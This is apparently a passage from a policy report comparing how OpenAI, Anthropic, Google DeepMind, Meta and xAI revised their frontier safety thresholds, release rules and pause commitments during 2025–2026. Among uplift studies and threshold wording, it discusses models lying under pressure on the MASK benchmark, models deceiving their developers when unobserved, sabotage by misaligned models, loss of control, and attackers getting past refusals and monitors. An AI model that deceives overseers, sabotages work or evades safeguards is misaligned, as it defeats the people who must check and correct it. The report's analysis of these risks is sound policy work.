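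On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, above the experts' average. On a similar test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31 percent for experts. Across all the tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The researchers report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the change.

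The comparison with experts is based on only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, who took the written tests. AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, probably because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. On many tests, the models alone did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were discarding or spoiling good answers.

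Nearly 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be reducing the need for expertise, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. Their experiment supports this for written expertise, but they say that what happens in a physical laboratory is still an urgent open question.

### Novices in a laboratory

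A trial published the same month addressed that question with models of the same generation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI search summaries and chatbots blocked. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

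The participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. Across the tasks, AI users also tended to get further before they stopped,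 and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the chance of success by up to about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the model puts the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent. The analysis was not part of the original plan, which is another reason to treat the result as tentative.

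The trial gives no sign that modest gains multiply over a long project. Three independent steps with an uplift of 1.4 each would give about 2.7 overall, but the estimate for completing all three central tasks was 1.32. The interval for that estimate, from 0.69 to 2.35, is also wide.

### Why the two experiments differ

The participants' conversations with the models partly explain why AI helped much more with written tasks than in the lab. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong when people asked for help assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows sterile technique better than text. During the trial, participants with AI lost some faith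 in the models, while those without it became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

Skill at using the models may explain some of the rest. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suspect that better prompting would have got more from the models. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

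The trial is too small to show that AI makes no difference. Its planners assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and in a separate survey experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed an effect large enough to concern a security official.

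The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had to stop after eight weeks and avoid studying at home. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the results better reflect what the models could do than what a customer could have got from them.

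The control group had no AI, so the comparison is fairly close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold, although the internet offered more in 2025 than in 2021. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 gave novices some help, but probably not enough to make many of them competent virologists. Most of the participants' work was done before GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, even for the period they studied.

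### Where models stand now

Companies have had to classify new models without waiting for such trials. In June 2025 OpenAI still rated o3 below High in biology, as BGR reported, but later that year it began applying the High safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had already adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model gave novices dangerous help.

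Anthropic's language has since become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's thresholds, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons, providing information specific enough to save even experts a lot of time. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached that threshold but not the one for novel weapons, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. It also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached the non-novel threshold.

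When Anthropic "treats" a model as having reached a threshold, it is deciding on the model's safeguards. It can do this without proof that a novice could build a weapon with the model, and nobody could ethically run the experiment that would prove it. The classification is therefore a reasonable precaution and does not contradict Hong and colleagues' results.

The threshold now in doubt is the one for novel weapons. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold, but was much less sure than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

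Anthropic had reworded this threshold only weeks before. The version 3.0 wording concerned help to teams with expert backing, so significant uplift to well-resourced groups might have been enough to meet it, if that uplift extended to novel weapons of catastrophic potential. The new wording also required the model to replace the rare specialist. There is a good case for the stricter test, since many experts can already make use of a capable assistant and the shortage of top specialists may be what holds a dangerous team back. But Anthropic made the change just as it would have become difficult to argue that the model fell below the old threshold.

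Outsiders have begun to check these judgements. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's later finding that Mythos 5.1 also falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. It flags the company's dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that its reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May 2026.

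## Numerical limits removed from thresholds for AI research ability and honesty

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons concern harm that someone could do with a model's help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research, which doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The worry is that faster progress could take a company past its other thresholds before it had tested for them or built safeguards. OpenAI warns that its current oversight might then fail to catch new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it added such a threshold in October 2024. It also thought that models that could speed up AI research might be an early sign of AI that could automate research in other fields.

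Safety testing is slow by comparison. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, ran for eight weeks, long enough for a developer to produce two new generations of models at the pace OpenAI describes for its Critical level.

Google DeepMind has removed its figure for how much acceleration of AI research is too much. Anthropic still gives a figure but has changed the quantity that the figure multiplies, and OpenAI has not changed its figure since April 2025. xAI has dropped a numerical limit on how often its models may lie.

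### Faster researchers and faster progress

An acceleration of "2x" could mean that researchers get twice as much done, or that AI systems improve twice as fast. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a company that, in a normal year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. If progress were twice as fast, the company would make two years of gains in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

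Doubling researchers' productivity could fall far short of this. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to thinking and coding, and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding twice as fast, a ten-week project takes seven and a half weeks, and researchers finish a third more projects each year. The second row of the table assumes that algorithms then improve a third faster, while computing power grows as before.

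| What AI changes | Gain from algorithms | Gain from computing power | Total gain in a year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Thinking and coding go twice as fast | 4.3 | 3 | 13 | 1.17 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 27 | 3 | 81 | 2 |

The company's staff could work twice as fast while its models improved only about 17 percent faster. Algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed to double the overall rate of improvement.

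### How Google DeepMind's "2x" disappeared

From February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed the wording to "has been used" and "substantially accelerating from historical rates", as Zhu records. Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

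The removal of the 2x figure is the most obvious change but perhaps the least important, because Google DeepMind had offered it only as an example and the threshold did not specify how to measure AI progress. The new baseline could matter more, since "historical rates" may come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research. If progress reached one and a half times the 2020–2024 rate and the company then took that as its baseline, a further doubling would mean three times the 2020–2024 rate.

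The removal of "can" may be the most important change. Under the earlier text, a model could reach the threshold before anyone had used it to accelerate research. The later text applies only after the acceleration has happened. That is easier to judge than a forecast, but it gives little warning.

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind merged its categories for AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It also introduced a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

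### Anthropic's successive thresholds

Anthropic has moved in the other direction on numbers, from a description of a researcher's job to a stated rate of progress.

| Version | What a model must do | Baseline for the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development | None in Anthropic's summary |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research (lower level) or dramatically speed up effective scaling (higher level) | None in Anthropic's summary |
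| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the rate of progress | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, or the fastest extended rate seen without them, whichever is higher |

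On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level in version 2.1, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached that level, Anthropic would have had to describe the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because it gave the public much of that analysis without Anthropic having to decide whether the model matched a junior researcher.

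Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level threshold. A new threshold partly replaced it, covering AI systems that a company relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This addresses the danger from misaligned models more directly, but the new policy's limit on research ability is much looser. A model that could do the work of every junior researcher would have reached the old threshold, but it would reach the current research threshold only if it could also replace the senior staff or had doubled the rate of progress.

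In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that doubling meant twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers, as some readers of version 3.0 had thought. That can be a far more demanding test, as the table of gains shows. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, though in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. One change replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with an estimate of how fast progress would be without significant help from AI, a rate nobody can observe.

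The July revision raised the threshold again. If *r* is the actual or expected rate of progress, *b* the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and *h* the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without such contributions, the numerical tests are:

version 3.1: r ≥ 2b

version 3.4: r ≥ 2 × (the larger of b and h)

Suppose an index of capability once rose by 10 points a year. Computing power then becomes scarce, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. That is twice the rate without AI, so it passes the numerical test in version 3.1. In version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 20. The new test is never easier than the old one, and it is harder whenever progress without AI would have slowed.

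Anthropic also changed a second condition. In version 3.1, the condition was met if a continuation of the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. In version 3.4, the continuation must seem "likely to lead" to it.

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. This argument is reasonable because safety staff have to keep up with the rate of progress, whatever its cause. But in the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, and the shortage of computing power hides this. If the shortage ended, progress could speed up sharply with little warning.

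Anthropic promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold, so a higher threshold can postpone that duty. Anthropic also made a matching change to its California compliance framework on 24 July, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

### OpenAI's one-fifth rule

In April 2025, OpenAI created a separate category for AI self-improvement, which it had previously treated as part of model autonomy. A model is rated High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. This threshold has a baseline year but no figure for how much faster research must become.

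OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and recognises two signs of this. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The later sign is that, for several months, improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take one-fifth as long as they did in 2024 (for example, four weeks).

OpenAI requires stronger security controls at the High threshold, and its usual promise to halt development applies at the Critical threshold. Progress at twice the 2024 rate, Google DeepMind's old example, would not meet the one-fifth rule. Progress at four times the 2024 rate would not meet it either, although a superhuman agent could exist at either rate.

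The one-fifth rule is easier to check than Anthropic's comparison with a world without AI's help, because it has a fixed baseline and uses calendar time. OpenAI still has to decide what counts as an equivalent improvement. The rule is also slow to take effect, since three months at five times the 2024 rate would bring fifteen months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted. The early sign is supposed to prevent this delay, but it depends on judgement because OpenAI does not define "superhuman". OpenAI would mainly use the number to confirm that judgement afterwards.

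### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI attached a number to a different danger. In August 2025 it set a condition for deploying its models, which was that they had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The limit was still there in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December, which covers malicious use and loss of control.

MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A tester first asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then gives it a reason to lie, for instance by telling it to act as a company's press officer and deny a product recall that it knows took place. The denial counts as a lie because the model knows about the recall. It would be a mistake if the model sincerely believed that there had been no recall, so MASK measures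 honesty separately from knowledge.

The limit was very lenient, because a model could lie in 499 of 1,000 such tests and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The objection is strong, because in MASK the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, while the more serious fear is that a model will deceive its developers for its own purposes, perhaps only when it expects to get away with it. A model could do this and still score well on MASK. The score has some value, since people who supervise a model need it to report truthfully on its work, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

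xAI removed the limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. In its place, as Zhu records, xAI promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, "incorporating a margin of security", and to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The new test covers more dangers than lying, which is an improvement. But an outsider could have run MASK on a released model and compared the result with xAI's limit, and no one can do that with a margin of unstated size. xAI had also said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, which would have been a better answer to the criticism than removing the number.

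### When a number helps

A company can more easily claim to be below a threshold when the threshold is vague. If the pace of AI progress had doubled in the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind would have found it awkward to deny that the acceleration was substantial, because its own example was 2x. The later wording makes that easier to deny. But a precise number can do harm if it measures the wrong thing. A company might train its models to do well on MASK and neglect forms of deception that the benchmark doesn't test.

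Anthropic's experience gives some support to both views. Its entry-level threshold had no number, and ruling out that a model had reached it became difficult. Its current threshold has a number, but the company says this one too "has proven difficult to operationalize". The word "double" adds little precision because Anthropic must first estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. A number constrains a company most when outsiders can also check the baseline and the method of measurement. By that standard, OpenAI's one-fifth rule is the best of the thresholds for AI research.

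Developers have also removed numerical triggers for testing models. Zhu notes that before February 2026, Anthropic required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The six-month interval it had set in 2024 could also trigger an assessment. Anthropic now promises risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Naver had aimed to test its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. In July 2026, it replaced this schedule with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact.

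Numbers are easier to defend as triggers for testing, because a trigger only has to catch models that deserve a closer look. If it catches a harmless one, the company runs an unnecessary evaluation. For AI research, a developer could similarly use a simple measure of speed to trigger an investigation and leave the final decision to people. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties, but version 3.4 does not include any for AI research.

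## From "do not release" to "release with safeguards"

Once a company decides that a model is over a threshold, its framework determines whether the model can be released. OpenAI and Meta have both rewritten this part of their frameworks to allow release with safeguards. Both companies already took safeguards into account under their old rules, even though those rules read like bans on releasing dangerous models.

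### OpenAI's two release rules

Under the Beta framework, OpenAI scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release the model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below in every category. OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, two months before replacing it.

OpenAI planned to get the second score by running the same capability tests on the safeguarded model, under the worst conditions it knew of. In OpenAI's sample scorecard, an imaginary model that can carry out a chain of actions, such as renting a server, scores Medium for autonomy before safeguards. With safeguards, it can take only single steps on explicit instruction, and its score falls to Low. Safeguards in this scheme work by reducing what the model can do for its user.

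Version 2 has no second score. Before release, a model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards do this against malicious users by showing any of three things: that those users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would stop them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm, or that only people it can trust have access. OpenAI also writes in its change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

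OpenAI does not explain why it now thinks the old method was flawed, but two problems are easy to see. Rerunning a biology test cannot measure the effect of banning suspicious accounts, because the test involves no accounts. The method can also make a model look safer than it is if the model refuses every test question but answers when a user disguises the request in a way the testers did not anticipate.

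### One model under both rules

Suppose OpenAI has a model that could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. The model counts as High under both versions of the framework, so its release depends on the safeguards.

| Safeguards | Beta rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests, and testers using every attack they know get only help that would be useful to experts | Release, because the score falls to Medium | Release likely |
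| Only vetted laboratories can use the model | Release possible | Release possible |
| Testers can get past the refusals, but monitors catch most attackers early | Release doubtful, because the model still scores High when retested | Release possible |
| The model withstands all known attacks, but OpenAI has no quick way to fix new ones | Release, because the score falls to Medium or below | Release possible, but OpenAI's safety advisers may ask for more |

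The rules differ most in the third case. Suppose 100 people try to get the model's help with a pathogen. Twenty get past the refusals, and monitors stop 18 of them before they learn anything important. The old capability tests would show that a persistent user can still get dangerous help. Under the new rule, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to focus on the two people who succeed and decide whether two is few enough.

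The Beta version gave no number for this either, but it did describe what safeguards had to achieve. A model at Medium could give meaningful help to experts but not to people with only basic training. OpenAI could have argued that good monitoring brought the model down to that level, since its February 2025 update listed monitoring and enforcement among its safeguards, but it had no test to support that argument.

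### How much OpenAI loosened its rule

The Beta rule also took safeguards into account, and OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that the 2025 revision first allowed OpenAI to release High models.

Most importantly, OpenAI gave up its fixed target. The old rule required it to find that the safeguarded model was no worse than Medium, a level it had described publicly. The Beta version did not require OpenAI to publish its scores, but the company gave ratings in its system cards that outsiders could compare with the description. Version 2 adds a promise to publish information about the safeguards on High models, but OpenAI can call the remaining risk sufficiently small without saying how large it is.

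OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. In the Beta version, it said that qualified independent parties would audit both the capability tests and the safeguards. Version 2 provides for outside testing of the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

In other respects the new rule is stricter. OpenAI has to assess each safeguard separately instead of relying on a single score. It must also consider harm a misaligned model could cause without a malicious user. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the rule requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The Beta version limited external releases of models rated High, but required only better security for internal use.

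OpenAI never had to apply the old rule, so we can't know how strictly it would have done so. When it published version 2, it said that even without safeguards its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. The revision improved the method for judging safeguards but made the final judgement harder to check, and OpenAI had to make that judgement within three months.

### Meta's change

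In the framework Meta published in February 2025, the entry for High in the table of risk thresholds begins with "Do not release" (Meta, 2025). Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced those words with "Deploy with mitigations" in April 2026.

| Rule for a High model | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the model High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
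| Consequence | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What safeguards must achieve | Moderate risk | The risk of a model rated moderate or lower, after validation |
| Access inside Meta | A core research team only | Heightened controls on access to the weights |

Meta uses the term "threat scenario" for a chain of events that could lead to catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex laboratory work.

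The 2025 text was ambiguous. Meta said flatly in one place that it would not release a High model externally, but in the table it promised to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate, and it permitted the release of moderate models. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* took this to mean that Meta would hold a High model back until safeguards had reduced the risk. That is the more natural reading, because the table gives no reason to reduce the risk to moderate if Meta could never release the model. On this reading, Meta's 2026 revision changed the heading more than it changed the rule.

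Meta's new rule is close to the one OpenAI abandoned in 2025, because both set a fixed target for the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta rates the model before adding safeguards, and can release it only if the safeguards bring the risk down to a level defined in the framework.

The change of heading still mattered, although the formal condition is much the same. Under "Do not release", withholding the model was the default and staff who wanted to release it had to show why they could, whereas "Deploy with mitigations" makes release the expected outcome. Meta also dropped the rule that only a core research team could use a High model, which loosened the framework however one reads the heading.

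Several other changes tightened the framework. The 2025 version covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. Version 2 also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models. A Meta model that trails its rivals can therefore fall under the rules. Meta also added loss of control to its list of dangers, promised public reports on its releases, and named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as responsible for the decisions.

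In its change log, Meta presents the switch from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to" as a change to the standard for both High and Critical. The new test is easier to meet because a model only has to be a material factor in an attack, rather than the essential one. This matters mostly for Critical, because the 2025 table already used the lower standard of significant uplift for High.

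### How strong Meta's evidence has to be

In its section on chemical and biological risks, Meta says it will not deploy a High model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. The 2025 framework had no equivalent requirement. It said Meta would test safeguards and might try to break them, but did not specify how well they had to perform.

In an example from the new framework, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that touch on the development of biological weapons. The minimum drops to 40 percent when testers use a typical collection of attacks.

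These numbers seem low for evidence that Meta calls strong. A model could meet them while giving unsafe answers to 20 of 100 dangerous questions when nobody is trying to trick it, and to 60 of 100 under attack. It is unclear whether the 40 percent applies to each attack separately or to all of them combined. If it applies separately, a person who tried several attacks could get unsafe answers to more than 60 questions. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models. Some of the questions may also be fairly harmless, so an unsafe answer is not necessarily a large step towards a weapon. Still, the example gives outsiders something specific to hold Meta to, which "sufficiently minimize" does not.

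For loss of control, Meta's example limits are a score of at least 40 percent on the honesty benchmark MASK and at most 50 percent on a test of misalignment in agents. If the MASK score is the share of tests in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in 60 percent of them and still pass. That would be looser than the MASK limit that xAI dropped two months later. Meta's limits apply once a model can, for example, reliably complete programming tasks that take a professional two hours, and Meta treats the results as one part of a wider judgement.

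In cybersecurity, Meta kept a temporary ban on deployment. It gives a model simple hacking challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75 percent success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has run harder, more realistic tests. This is a useful rule that does not depend on anyone's view of the safeguards.

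### Meta's reasons

Meta promises to justify each update to its framework in the change log. In the entry for version 2, Meta states, without giving a reason, that it changed the High measure from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and that every threshold now permits it to proceed once validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

Another part of Meta's framework may explain its motive. Meta says that weighing benefits along with risks helps it find safeguards that address a danger while preserving the model's benefits. For instance, a model might refuse the public's requests for dangerous information about biology, while vetted scientists use the same model with fewer restrictions. This is a reasonable argument for releasing some High models, but it doesn't explain what had changed by 2026, because Meta had already made the general point about benefits in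 2025, when its table still read "Do not release".

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement published the next day, calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". It mentions the wider list of risks and the new reports, and says the update strengthens how the company makes deployment decisions. It does not mention that the framework dropped "Do not release". Meta disclosed that change in the change log, but someone who read only the announcement would have learned only about the changes that made the framework stricter.

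### The first releases under the newer rules

Anthropic was the first of these companies to sell a model under safeguards meant for dangerous capabilities. Its policy already allowed this. Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. For models that could give serious help with biological weapons, those measures were the ASL-3 standard.

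Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides the ASL-3 standard into two parts. The deployment part makes the model harder to misuse, and the security part protects its weights from theft. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed under the standard.

Anthropic had outlined the deployment safeguards in October 2024, in a plan it said was not binding. It would vet customers who needed looser restrictions. Classifiers would check users' requests and the model's answers as the model wrote them, and could interrupt a dangerous answer partway through. An inexpensive model would then scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone found a new way round the safeguards, staff would retrain the classifiers or change the model's instructions until they had a better fix.

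Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but it could not rule this out, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic explained that its policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model requires. The company also wanted to develop and refine the protections before it had to depend on them.

OpenAI did something similar on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any product. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Version 2 of its framework therefore required safeguards against misuse and stronger security before release.

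Anthropic used "cannot rule out" to mean that it could no longer show its model was safe enough for the lower standard. OpenAI said it had not shown its model to be dangerous but would act as if it had. The practical result was the same, and neither company gave its estimate of the chance that its model had crossed the threshold. A developer could truthfully make either statement whether it put that chance at 5 percent or 60 percent.

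The precaution still had some value. Filters for dangerous biology cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company has a reason to avoid them while the evidence is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted these drawbacks before the evidence was clear.

ChatGPT agent, the first release treated as High, might well have been allowed under the Beta rule too. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests would probably have done worse on a second run of the biology tests, and OpenAI could then have scored it Medium. The release of ChatGPT agent is therefore not evidence that the 2025 revision allowed a model that the old rule would have blocked.

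### The insiders Anthropic excluded

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's security requirements. Version 2.2 of its policy amended a footnote about insiders who could steal a model's weights.

Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, such as a skilled engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so an insider who is either sophisticated or working for a state now falls outside the standard.

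Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. They pointed out that the company counted employees as sophisticated if they had any access to systems that process model weights. It had not said which systems these were or how many of its staff could use them. If a large share of the technical staff could, the standard no longer required protection against many of the people best placed to steal a model.

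Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision and listed it on its website with a marked-up copy of the policy. In 2024, the company had also planned many controls on insiders, including temporary access to model weights that a second employee must approve, separate clearance levels, and exercises in which testers play a disloyal employee. The amendment did not remove these controls, but it let Anthropic declare that it met ASL-3 without showing that they would stop a sophisticated insider.

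There is a good case for excluding some insiders from the standard. Engineers need to work with the weights, and stopping a trusted expert from misusing that access is among the hardest problems in security. But the change is hard to call minor, because theft of the weights would undo most of the other safeguards. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic could have kept the old standard, launched Opus 4 with the protections it had, and said openly that those protections did not yet meet the requirement on insiders.

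People still disagree about what "insider" means. In a later argument about staff at the data-centre companies Anthropic uses, a defender of Anthropic said that the May amendment put the threat from those staff outside the policy. A critic replied that "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own employees or, at most, its contractors, which would mean the standard still has to protect the weights from a data-centre employee.

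*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Obsolete article about the launch, makes a wider accusation in its title. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and critics said it launched Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic's side replied that the policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4, and that the company had tested Opus 4 for them. Both claims can be true, because a policy can specify which capabilities require stronger safeguards without defining those safeguards.

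### Whether OpenAI's text guarantees any safeguards

The harshest assessment of OpenAI's new rule is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), which bases the conclusion in its title on an affordance analysis. An affordance is something an object makes possible or encourages, as a door handle encourages people to pull. Design scholars use the idea to study technologies, and the paper applies it to a policy document. It examines how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI towards each action, using a scale that separates what a document demands from what it requests, encourages or allows.

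The paper finds that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, requires evaluation of none, and does not guarantee the time, money or independence that an evaluation would need. It also finds that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities for severe harm, and lets the chief executive decide alone to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. The framework only requests oversight by the board's safety committee.

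The finding about the chief executive is the strongest, because the framework does not require the board to review a release that leadership approves without its advisers. This suggests that "we won't deploy" is not a firm promise.

The finding about evaluation is more doubtful. OpenAI writes that every covered model undergoes its automated tests before deployment, and that models rated High "must have" adequate safeguards. These are worded as demands. The paper can call them requests only by counting the fact that no one outside OpenAI could enforce them, and it does describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But almost any voluntary policy would fail that standard, including the Beta version, which also let leadership act without the advisers. The method is therefore of little use for judging whether the 2025 revision made things worse.

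The point about Medium capabilities has a similar problem. OpenAI had been releasing Medium models since 2024 under the old rule, and version 2 no longer uses the term. The paper also cites press reports to say that such capabilities have allegedly already facilitated numerous deaths. If so, that is a serious matter for OpenAI's other policies, but it does not show that models below High can cause harm on the scale the framework covers.

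An analysis of a framework's text also cannot show what a company will do. The paper is right that OpenAI's framework left it free not to apply the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI could have said that the evidence was too weak, but it applied them.

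## Commitments to pause development, and what replaced them

Rules about release don't cover the harm a dangerous model could lead to before it is released. Thieves could steal its weights during training, or it could break into other companies' systems during testing. A developer's strongest response to these dangers is to stop building the model until better protections are in place. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this, but dropped the promise in February 2026. OpenAI still has such a rule for models at its Critical threshold, and had to decide how to apply it when Astra reached that level.

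### Anthropic's pause in three versions of its policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each AI Safety Level. Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever it was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. It allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency.

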